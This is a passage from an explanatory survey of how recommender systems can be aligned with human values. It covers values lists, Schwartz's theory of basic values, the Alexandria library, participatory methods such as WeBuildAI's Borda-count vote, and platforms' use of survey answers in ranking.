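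7. Many important questions require a platform's private data or experiments on the platform, but concerns about privacy, security, competition and cost make it hard for outside researchers to work with companies.
8. Lawmakers and engineers use different terms, and a word such as "amplification", which appears in several proposed laws, has no clear technical meaning for most recommenders.

The first four overlap with the directions of the 2021 paper, but the advice on feedback had changed. In 2021, Stray and his co-authors looked for new kinds of interaction that would avoid dependence on surveys. In the 2022 preprint, Stray and colleagues called asking users about their experience "the most promising solution", which the journal version softened to "one promising solution". Companies already trained models to predict users' answers, but the group knew of essentially no public research on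 the technique.

Asking people what they think of items is an old idea. GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked readers in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later used star ratings, according to Partnership on AI. Designers turned to clicks and purchases because too few people rated anything. Surveys also get too few responses, and people who answer them may differ from those who don't. The workshop proposed paying a panel of users to answer more often, perhaps once a day.

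Stray and colleagues declined to offer a general theory of how to align recommenders with values, because they thought the field was too young for one. They also declined to rank the values they had collected, which made it easier for a group with such varied employers to agree but left designers without guidance when two values conflict. On the first open problem, they acknowledged in the journal version that they "have not provided a process for eliciting input from stakeholders". Without such a process, companies would go on choosing which concerns to address and how much weight to give them, which the 2021 paper had criticised.

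## Which values should a recommender serve, and what do the lists leave out?

A ranking formula can include a value only if someone has named it and found a way to measure it. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values in 2022 from earlier documents and expert opinion. Some later researchers adopted a psychological theory in which values compete, while others combined several lists into one large library. These approaches give designers different tools for handling conflicts between values.

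### How Stray and colleagues made their list

Stray and colleagues began with four compilations, including a survey of policy documents on AI ethics and two from the engineering body IEEE. One of the IEEE compilations is a collection of well-being measures relevant to AI, and the other is a process for designing systems ethically.

The fourth was a research project at the BBC, the British public broadcaster. According to *Human Values Research* (2021), BBC staff reviewed the psychological literature, held interviews and focus groups, ran large surveys and card-sorting exercises, and checked the results with university partners. Kerlin (2021), who wrote up the project and later co-authored the 2022 list, names the 14 resulting values, which include "being safe & well", "growing myself", "receiving recognition" and "pursuing pleasure".

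Stray and colleagues merged the four lists and added a set of virtues for a technological age from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They drew on feminist ethics for the ethic of care, which emphasises responsibility to particular people, and on African philosophy for the idea that people exist through their relationships with others. They also added known problems of recommenders, such as polarization.

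The Partnership on AI then surveyed about 40 people from its member organisations. Each chose a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. They also discussed the values in small groups at a workshop. The authors revised the list over several rounds, aiming for entries more specific than "do good" but more general than a particular metric.

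### What is on the list

The 2022 preprint has 31 values. The journal version has 32, because Stray and colleagues added entertainment, and it sorts them under six themes:

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
| Well-being | Well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition; self-expression and authenticity; care, compassion and empathy; personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
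| Legal and human rights | Privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness, equality and equity; accessibility and inclusiveness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
| Public discourse | Accuracy; diversity; knowledge; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | Safety and security |
| Societal values | Progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

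Among these values, "control" means control over the recommender, while "agency" means control over the rest of one's life, which a recommender might support by suggesting a course or a job. "Knowledge" is about keeping people informed, which takes more than accuracy because a feed of true stories can still be trivial.

An appendix gives each value an interpretation, one or more indicators that might show whether a recommender supports it, and examples of design changes. Three entries show how much the quality varies:

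| Value | Interpretation | Indicator | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, constructive discourse | Many political groups can express their ideas and take part in public life | Measures of polarization, on issues or in feelings towards the other side | Show more ideologically diverse content; select civil conversations; optimise the polarization measures |
| Freedom of expression | Platforms should not stop users from expressing opinions, or unduly limit how far their posts spread | An assessment, made in advance, of how a business activity might affect human rights | Openness about suppressed content; appeals against removal |
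| Safety, security | The system works without harming anyone, and does not add to stress, anxiety or a sense of harassment | The sense that most people can be trusted | Moderation of hate speech; parental controls; a way to report harmful content |

A team could work with the first entry, because researchers already use its measure and one of its suggestions, selecting civil conversations, is a change to ranking. The indicator for free expression is a procedure, so it gives a team no number to compare before and after a change. The indicator for safety, trust in strangers, comes from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and depends on much besides what a feed shows.

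### Schwartz's circle

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of ten basic values and how they relate to one another. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) divided the same range of values into 19. Epstein and colleagues compared these 19 values with people's behaviour on X.

Schwartz places the values around a circle. Neighbours share a motivation, so a person can usually pursue both at once, while values on opposite sides pull against each other. The circle has four broad regions. The names below are the simplified ones that Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, showed to users of X:

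| Region | Values | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

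According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere feel a conflict between openness and conservation, and another between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Pleasure, reputation and humility lie on the borders between these four regions.

A good deal of evidence supports the theory. The 2012 study tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Its data distinguished all 19 and "largely" supported their predicted order around the circle. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries. Individuals differ substantially in how they rank the values, but the average rankings are similar across most societies.

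A small set of general values suits a recommender mainly because it can cover a wide range of values without an endless list. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention another project that catalogued more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They preferred a small set that covers the main ways in which values differ, and they expect most specific values to be versions of those in the set. They argue that general values are useful because they guide people across situations, from cooperating with others to voting.

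People don't necessarily want their feeds to reflect the values they hold, though. Someone who values tradition might open X for jokes. In one of the experiments, 47 people could adjust a slider for each of the 19 values. The average correlation between the values a person held, according to a questionnaire, and the values they asked for in their feed was 0.39, which is a clear link but far from an exact match.

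The same 47 people followed the circle only weakly. If they had reasoned as the theory predicts, they would have moved neighbouring values in the same direction and opposite values in different directions. The correlation between the distance separating two values and the product of their weights was −0.15, which has the predicted sign but is small. (The formula printed for distance runs from 1 for neighbours to −1 for opposites, which would reverse the meaning of that sign. The authors' reading makes sense only if they used ordinary distance.)

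### The Alexandria library

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, took the opposite approach and collected as many usable values as they could. Their library draws on six value systems. Three are classics of social science: Milton Rokeach's survey of values, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The fourth is the 2022 list. The last two describe what members of Reddit communities value and how users of the Chinese network Weibo respond to posts by tourism organisations.

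The six systems contained about 145 values. Two researchers cut these to 111 by removing values that depend heavily on personal taste and values that a reader could not identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, which is a property of a whole feed. A language model then labelled posts from the feeds of 100 users for each value. When two values tended to appear in the same posts, with a correlation of at least 0.6, the researchers merged them and kept the first. For example, they merged Rokeach's "happiness" into "cheerful". The final library has 78 values.

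The resulting library mixes "wisdom", "equality" and "salvation" with "asking for a better deal" and "spam, reposts, bots". Kolluri and colleagues accept that designers may want a clearer boundary between values and topics, because without one the library could become a set of content filters.

The library's size did seem to help. In an experiment with 257 users of X, most people could choose from only one of the six systems. Afterwards, 84 of their answers named something they had wanted and could not find, and 55 of these had a counterpart in the full library. The two researchers who judged the matches agreed only moderately, but they counted a match only when both saw one. The library still had nothing for people who wanted posts about building great wealth, or about "queerness" or "ally-ship".

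In the experiment, what people appeared to value also depended on what else was on the list. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who saw "equality" as part of a single system gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise substitutes, such as "broadminded" or "tolerance". In 78 comparisons, the weights of 18 values differed significantly between the two conditions, while chance alone would produce about four such differences. A company that surveyed its users with a short list could therefore conclude that they care a great deal about equality, when they would have given it less weight on a longer list.

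### Free expression against safety

Stray and colleagues give free expression and safety as an example of two values in tension, because if users can post anything they like, others may feel threatened. Their entries for these values suggest that a platform could remove hate speech, tell authors what it has suppressed, and let them appeal. These steps would make removal fairer, but they don't help a designer decide how far down the feed to put a harsh but permitted post. They belong to content moderation, which the preprint largely sets aside to concentrate on choosing among the items that remain. The entries include no metric for free expression and only a general survey question for safety, so a team could not tell how much of one it had given up for the other.

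In Schwartz's theory, free expression is closest to independent thought and action, and safety is closest to personal and societal security. These lie on opposite sides of his circle of values, so the theory predicts that free expression and safety will conflict. A designer could use this to warn a user who turns up both, or to ask which matters more.

But "safety" can also mean protecting a minority from abuse. That meaning is closer to equality, which the theory defines partly as protection for all people and places in a region next to openness to change. The same dispute can therefore look like a deep conflict or a mild one, depending on what people mean by "safety." The circle also describes conflicts among one person's priorities. When a post is hostile, the person who wants to speak and the person who feels threatened are usually different people, and the theory offers no way to decide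 between them.

Alexandria has no values named "freedom of expression" or "safety, security", as the 2022 list does. Its nearest equivalents are "self-expression, authenticity", which the user could turn up, and "offensive, abusive, harassing content or behaviors", which the user could turn down. The software rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each chosen value. For example, a furious rant might rate 2 for self-expression and 1 for abuse, while a calm personal post might rate 1 and 0. The software then multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds the results.

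- With weights of 1 and −0.5, the rant scores 1.5 and the calm post 1.
- With weights of 0.4 and −1, the rant scores −0.2 and the calm post 0.4.

The user can settle a conflict between values either way, but nothing in the Alexandria library indicates that the values conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues criticise Alexandria for this, because an algorithm has to put some values ahead of others. Kolluri and colleagues leave handling conflicts to future work.

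The criticism also applies to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' own system, which lets users set each of the 19 weights separately and then adds up the results, much as Alexandria does. They acknowledge that their sliders "masked some of these conflicts". So far, the circle has influenced which values they offer and how they analyse people's choices, but not how the system combines the results.

### Values in a post and values in a platform

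The same value can mean different things on different lists. Most entries on the 2022 list describe what a platform should do for people, while Schwartz's values and Alexandria's, as these researchers use them, describe what a post expresses. On the 2022 list, transparency means that a platform explains its recommendations and discloses changes to its ranking. In Alexandria, a user who turns up "transparency and explainability" gets more posts that offer clear and truthful information about systems, but this doesn't make the platform itself more transparent.

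The system of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues has a similar problem with safety. Its scale gives a post 0 for a value if the post either contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it. Someone who turns up personal security will see more posts in favour of safety, but a threat will get the same security score as a recipe. Alexandria can deal with abuse only because one of its sources happened to list it as a separate item.

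The Alexandria library includes 17 of the 31 values from 2022 by name, although Kolluri and colleagues count only 10 in their own table. The missing ones include privacy, control, accountability and fairness. These are no less important, but Kolluri and colleagues needed values they could identify in a single post, and someone who wants more privacy is asking the company to handle data differently. Any method that works only by scoring posts will leave out such values.

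### Means, ends and double counting

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that many of the values they list are mainly means to others. Privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability get much of their importance from serving three principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, and justice. Well-being poses a similar problem, because they describe it as encompassing many of the other values.

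This overlap matters once someone weights the values. Suppose a company scored its recommender on all 32 values and took a plain average. Autonomy would count under agency and again through control, privacy and transparency, while environmental sustainability would count once. The average would therefore depend on how finely the list divides each subject, even though it weights every value equally. Schwartz's values also overlap, but designers can at least see from his theory which ones are close together.

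### Indicators borrowed from elsewhere

Many of the indicators on the 2022 list come from surveys about people's lives as a whole. One for well-being asks whether people agree that "the conditions of my life are excellent", which depends far more on health, work and family than on a feed. The indicator for progress is the United Nations Human Development Index, which rates entire countries. The authors knew of no design change for that value.

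Other indicators fit recommenders better but could mislead. For control, the list suggests asking people whether they feel in control of their news feed. A platform could raise its score on this question by adding a slider that has no effect. Stray and colleagues cite research in which fake controls made users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of real controls.

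The first indicator of usefulness is long-term retention, which most companies already pursue. If Kleinberg and colleagues' model is right, a recommender could do well on this measure without serving its users any better than it does now.

### Whose list is it?

The people consulted in 2022 were a small group of professionals. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation before the workshop, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all the participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues expected this bias, so they drew on care ethics, African philosophy and virtues from several cultures. They also point out that the BBC's research had involved ordinary users. These precautions were reasonable, but asking people who live by those traditions would have been much better than reading about them.

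The bias may have affected the societal values in particular. The journal version covers progress, labour, duty, tradition and sustainability in one short paragraph. Stray and colleagues explain that these did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, and that their importance varies considerably between cultures. With so few participants from outside the United States, this brief treatment may reflect who attended the workshop more than how relevant the values are.

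People who don't use a platform get little attention on any of the lists. They count as stakeholders in the 2022 paper, and a few indicators, such as voter turnout, could capture effects on them, but most of the survey measures would go to users. The other two systems take their weights from the person reading the feed, so non-users cannot set any. As one remedy, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can push a value above or below its usual level in the population, but they have not tested this.

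One response to these gaps is to choose values for a single setting instead of making a general list, as *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) does for digital archives. Such a list can be more concrete, but each new setting needs its own.

Stray and colleagues would accept much of this criticism, since they doubted that a complete list was possible and did not set out to find universal values. They wanted to give engineers, lawyers and social scientists a shared language, and to base existing debates on "a reasonably broad set of values". The list has had some success by that standard, because Kolluri and colleagues used it as one of their six sources. But the two groups use "transparency" to mean quite different things, so people who share the list's vocabulary still need to check that they mean the same things by it.

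## Who has had a say in what a recommender optimises?

Even with an agreed list of values, designers must decide whose priorities win when people disagree. Stray and colleagues held that designers must consider stakeholders' opinions or ask for them. Some ways of asking give stakeholders much more power than others. A company that interviews people can still ignore them, but it gives up some control over the outcome if it puts their own priorities into the algorithm.

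### Interviews with musicians

Creators have a strong claim to be consulted, because their success can depend on a feed whose ranking formula uses predictions about the viewer. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, interviewed nine musicians between December 2019 and March 2020. They asked, for example, how many of a listener's 100 recommendations should be new artists, and whether an artist with more music should get more recommendations. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists’ Voices*, put mostly the same questions to 17 artists in the Netherlands two years later.

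The Dutch artists wanted more control over which of their music the software recommends and to whom, and they expected platforms to make recommendations more diverse. But they disagreed about whether platforms should intervene to promote local music or improve gender balance, so a designer could not satisfy all of them on either question.

The artists' wishes can also conflict with those of listeners. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) examines this conflict for an independent streaming service. According to the researchers' own analysis, not interviews, artists want the same chance of being recommended whatever their popularity, while listeners want music that suits their tastes. As a compromise, the paper proposes recommending some unfamiliar music and telling the listener that the choice is a bold one.

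The conflict may be milder than it looks. Dinnissen and Bauer found that artists often took listeners' preferences into account. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) reports interviews in which very few users had thought about fairness to the people whose work a platform recommends, but many said it was important to them after a short discussion. Most still weren't sure how it would affect their own recommendations, so their approval is weak evidence of how much worse a playlist they would accept.

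Even a modest aim, such as helping artists to build an audience, is hard to measure. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) points out that a service might recommend an artist to people who want something else and never act on the recommendation. Counting how often it recommends the artist would then overstate the help. Counting the new listeners the recommender introduces is better, but a low count is a bad sign for an emerging artist and may not matter to a superstar.

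Artists have also acted on their own initiative. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), more than 28,000 signed "Justice at Spotify", a union campaign that was part of a wider push for transparency and fairer pay. The same work explores whether emerging artists could gain exposure by getting their fans to influence the recommender collectively.

### Workshops that design a measure

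Workshops can go further than interviews by asking people to design the measures themselves. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with six content creators and seven users of dating apps. The participants described unfair treatment, set goals based on it, and designed metrics, specifying the data each would need and the score that would count as fair.

The creators mostly complained that too few people saw their work. One proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5% between demographic groups. Another wanted to measure how much of a person's feed comes from accounts with few followers. Two wanted platforms to show posts to a creator's followers first, though one recognised that this could trap users in a bubble. The dating app users had nearly the opposite complaint, because the apps had shown their profiles to people they had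 tried to exclude. A general rule in favour of exposure would therefore help the creators but harm the dating app users.

Creators also disagreed with each other. An illustrator regarded AI-generated art as theft and wanted Instagram to ban it, but another member of the same group made AI-generated art and thought a ban would be unfair, so no metric could satisfy both. A dating app user warned that a platform could meet its fairness target for a small group by making the app so unpleasant that most of the group left.

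These metrics remained proposals. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that were closer to a working recommender. They took place between December 2024 and June 2025 at Kiva, a US non-profit whose website has let 2.1 million people lend to borrowers around the world. Kiva recommends loans partly based on what a lender has funded before. In the workshops, nine employees from five departments discussed how to make Kiva's search results and emails fair.

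They disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and preferred to give lenders good filters and let them decide. They also disagreed about personalised recommendations. Showing lenders more of what they already like may keep them lending and so raise more money for borrowers as a whole, but it favours some borrowers over others and narrows what lenders see.

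Each workshop chose three indicators. The most popular were the number of lenders who become regular users, and the funding rate of loans that are about to expire or are nearly funded. Nobody could say how improving one indicator would affect the others. The findings are meant to inform a dashboard that staff can use to discuss such trade-offs, rather than to add a term directly to the ranking formula.

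Borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that arrange the loans did not take part in the workshops, and Kiva staff spoke for them. The researchers chose staff because they understand the trade-offs and will make the decisions. That is sensible if the aim is a tool that Kiva will use, but it is a weaker way to learn what borrowers want.

*Project HERMES*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, offers some evidence that the choice of participants matters. KInIT sorted the people affected by a recommender by how much it affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, and gave priority for its workshops to those with a lot at stake and little influence. Participants rated the 31 values from the 2022 list on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group.

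Business staff emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency. People outside the organisation cared more about users' well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. Developers preferred values they could turn into software, such as transparency and accuracy, and often struggled with wider social concerns. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company that leaves the choice to its engineers will tend to get the values easiest to measure. KInIT's account omits the number of participants and the ranked lists, so the size of these differences is unclear.

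### A vote among models

In all these cases, somebody still had to turn what people said into an algorithm. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that earlier work contains little about how to do this, and quotes research on town planning in which planners had only their professional judgment to sort a mass of comments. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was the fullest early attempt to remove that step.

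They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or school has spare food, the charity chooses an organisation to receive it and a volunteer drives it there. Staff made these choices by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the people who need food most can miss out. The staff weren't sure how to balance volunteers' time against recipients' need.

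Lee and colleagues recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each participant began by training a model of their own priorities, choosing 40 to 50 times which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since they last received a donation.

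From these choices, the software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor:

score(recipient) = Σ weight × factor

This has the same form as a ranking formula, except that each person has their own weights. The method assumes that someone's judgment of an option varies a little between occasions, so a few inconsistent answers do little harm.

Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor. The 15 who finished the study then compared the model based on their rules with one trained on their choices, without knowing which was which. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with figures for both, the trained models agreed with people's answers on 50 new pairs 83% of the time on average, and the written rules agreed 78% of the time.

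People's answers depended on how they were asked. One staff member's rules favoured poverty and low income, but her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time, because the comparisons brought everyday problems to mind. She decided that the model trained on her choices was closer to what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, although they predicted his answers less well than the trained model did (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. The gap between behaviour and reflection that makes clicks hard to interpret can also appear when researchers ask people directly.

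### Counting the votes

For each new donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With three options, first place is worth 2 points, second 1 and last 0. The option with the most points wins.

Almost all the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose that a donation could go to a pantry, a kitchen or a shelter, and that everyone in a group agrees:

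| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Kitchen | Shelter |
| Recipients | 24 | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Kitchen | Pantry |

- Pantry: 46 × 2 = 92
- Kitchen: 46 × 1 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 119
- Shelter: 24 × 2 + 19 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 89

The kitchen wins, although only the volunteers put it first, because the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. If each group had voted only for its favourite, the pantry would have won with 46 votes. The result also depends on how the votes are divided among the groups. If each group had 25 votes, the kitchen and the shelter would tie.

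Each group's votes are divided equally among its members. With three staff members and eight recipients, each staff member has about 15 votes and each recipient has 3. Even donors gave their own group little weight. The participants chose this weighting themselves, mostly because staff know the whole operation, but it still gives the charity by far the largest say.

### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018, and compared its choices with those of the staff:

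| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas without longer drives, but it isn't clear how much of this came from the voting. The staff's choices were uneven partly by accident, because they tended to remember organisations they had recently helped. An algorithm written by the charity alone, using the same eight factors, might have done as well, but the study did not test one. The study was also a simulation, so it could not show whether volunteers would accept the trips or recipients would take the food.

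The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews, in which all the participants said that the charity's openness and the involvement of several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. Again there was no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a year-long project with a charity are probably well disposed towards it. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards because the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, but she still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it.

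Staff had wrongly assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time. The volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. This is a reason to be cautious about the Kiva workshops, where staff spoke for everyone else. The charity's exercise had a similar gap, because the people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explained that the charity had no contact details for the recipients, who usually didn't know where the food came from.

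This method would be much harder to apply to a social media feed. The algorithm took about five seconds per donation, and the researchers thought their method unsuitable for decisions needed in under a second. The algorithm also used only eight factors, all of which anyone can understand, while a large recommender may use hundreds of signals. A platform could instead use people's models to check its formula, a less direct use that Lee and colleagues suggest.

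Later researchers have borrowed parts of the idea. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) used voting methods inside a recommender to combine several definitions of fairness and tested them on existing data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using a Borda count to govern AI systems built from many people's models, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

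### Committees that deliberate

The people in Pittsburgh mostly worked alone, whereas members of a deliberating panel hear one another's reasons before they decide. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a version of such a panel for public budgets. A committee of citizens first agrees on a small number of areas in which projects should have an impact. Each member then distributes points among the areas by importance, and the results become parameters in the algorithm used to choose which projects get money. Officials don't have to interpret the discussion, because the procedure specifies how the points are used.

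A platform could use the same procedure to set the weights on its quality scores, with a committee deciding, for instance, how much informativeness should count relative to entertainment. A budget stays fixed for a while, but platforms change their weights often, so the decisions of a committee that met once would soon be out of date. A permanent committee would need the power to approve changes, or its members might lose interest. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without results leads to "participation fatigue".

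### The legitimacy objection

These efforts respond to a worry about ranking by values. Clicks have many faults, but they come from the user. When a platform ranks by values, someone decides what counts as "constructive" or "informative" and applies that judgment to people who never agreed to it. A company or a group of researchers could impose its own politics this way, perhaps without noticing.

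Participation reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Pittsburgh, participants chose the weights for factors that the researchers had selected from those people mentioned most often and for which good data existed. The researchers left out the type of organisation because they feared it would invite prejudice, a defensible value judgment that participants could not vote on.

One counterargument is that engagement ranking also imposes a choice, because every ranking formula has to reward something. A company that gives replies more weight than likes has made that choice for its users. A Kiva employee made much the same point about trying to get as many loans funded as possible, which "you can't really do" without favouring some loans. This argument shows that clicks aren't neutral, but not that every choice is equally legitimate. A formula that rewards replies, whatever they are about,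 involves less judgment of people's opinions than one that rewards tolerance.

Another reply is to let users set the weights, as Alexandria's sliders do. One Kiva employee proposed a simple version, in which lenders would decide on arrival whether Kiva should choose for them. Nobody would have to accept someone else's idea of a good feed, but few people touch such controls, so the company's default would still determine what most users see. User-set weights also give no say to anyone other than the user, such as an unknown musician.

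Votes and panels can include those people, and may give the people who lose a reason to accept the result, as they did for the volunteer who disagreed with the staff. But the Pittsburgh participants agreed on the basics. Every group's model favoured poorer areas, and the models differed mainly in how much. Lee and colleagues had not tried the method on people with polarised opinions, and said it might need public debate as well as voting in such cases. They also expected some participants to hold views that society finds unacceptable, and suggested limiting the vote to what universally agreed principles allow. For a political feed, people would dispute those limits too, and someone would have to set them before the voting began.

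## Can survey answers take the place of clicks?

Votes and panels take months to organise, but a platform can consult far more people by asking them about the post or video they have just seen. When Stray and colleagues recommended such surveys in 2022, they knew of essentially no public research on ranking with the answers. Staff at TikTok, Meta and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have since described their systems for doing this, adding to a 2020 paper from Google.

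A survey answer is less ambiguous than a click, as Jonathan Stray pointed out to Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. But platforms get so few answers that they have to estimate how users would have answered in nearly every other case.

### How a few answers reach every feed

Platforms first choose at random which viewings to ask about. In a survey that Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ran for Meta (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026), the question could follow any video, including one the person had skipped. Other companies ask about a narrower range of viewings. Kuaishou, for example, asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it learns little about videos that people abandon at once.

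Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which amounts to less than one answer for every 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found that users of a large commercial recommender were more likely to respond when they were satisfied. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate satisfaction. The usual remedy is "inverse propensity weighting", which weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability of getting it.

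Suppose a platform shows 100,000 surveys, half to frequent users and half to occasional ones:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers | 1,500 (3%) | 500 (1%) |
| "Satisfied" | 1,200 (80%) | 200 (40%) |

Of the 2,000 answers, 1,400 (70%) are "satisfied". With weighting, each frequent user's answer counts for about 33 people (1 ÷ 0.03) and each occasional user's for 100 (1 ÷ 0.01). The 1,200 satisfied frequent users represent 40,000 people and the 200 satisfied occasional users represent 20,000, so the estimate falls to 60%.

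In practice, a second model uses each person's history, the item and the context to estimate their chance of answering. When that chance is tiny, the answer gets a very large weight and could distort the training, so Christakopoulou's team limited the weights, accepting that some bias would remain. In a live test, their correction reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, most of all among the people least likely to answer. Unsatisfying experiences rose slightly among those most likely to answer.

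TikTok uses the same remedy, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. They checked how often their model gave a higher "dislike" score to a video that someone disliked than to one that someone didn't. Among the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer, this rate rose from 71% to 85.5%. But they could check only against people who did answer. If occasional users who ignore surveys are unhappier than those who respond, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the two groups, no weighting will reveal the difference.

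Next, the platform trains a model to predict the answer that any user would give about any item. This model's inputs usually include the user's past behaviour, and often the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do next. A predicted answer is therefore largely a new interpretation of behaviour. Survey answers are a rare but clear signal that helps to interpret more common ones, like the "See less often" button in Milli, Belli and Hardt's model of Twitter notifications.

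Finally, the platform adds the prediction to its ranking formula. Yu and colleagues write TikTok's version as a weighted sum of predicted survey answers plus the other scores, such as those for likes and follows. In the earlier example, the angry political post A scored 0.70 and the useful explainer B scored 0.25. Suppose the model predicts a 0.2 chance that the user would call A "worth your time" and a 0.6 chance for B, and the platform gives this prediction a weight of 2:

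- Post A: 0.70 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.10
- Post B: 0.25 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.45

B now ranks first, as it would with any weight above 1.125. With a weight of 1, A would stay ahead by 0.05. The company chooses how much weight to give users' answers.

### What platforms told one another

Participants in the industry workshop that sorted ranking metrics into six kinds also compared their experiences of using surveys. Five of the seven major platforms represented there already used item-level surveys. The findings appeared in 2024, with a journal version in 2025.

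One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. The predictions therefore explain only about 4% of the variation in answers and are unreliable for any single answer. They can still help a recommender, which picks a few items from hundreds. If both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, choosing the top tenth of items by predicted answer would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. The gain in a real feed would be smaller, because the prediction is only one of many terms in the ranking formula.

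Participants warned that answers depend heavily on wording. People often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5, and many items meet the low standard of "worth your time". YouTube once addressed this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" that had only one negative option.

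Platforms also tested different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. This can make a demotion more legitimate, because the company can show that users share its view of what is bad. But it also lets a company look for a harmless question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Surveys therefore only partly address the worry that platforms impose their own values, since the company may have picked the question for the answers users would give.

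Some evidence suggested that the technique works. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their predicted answers correlated with long-term retention, although others did not. Participants knew of no clear public evidence on this point.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, by contrast, calls surveys "far from pervasive" as signals for recommending content, and reports that companies often use them to gauge general sentiment instead. Companies worry that the answers will be noisy or too few, and that interruptions will annoy people. Both accounts may be right, because the workshop drew on large platforms, which can collect enough answers even at very low response rates.

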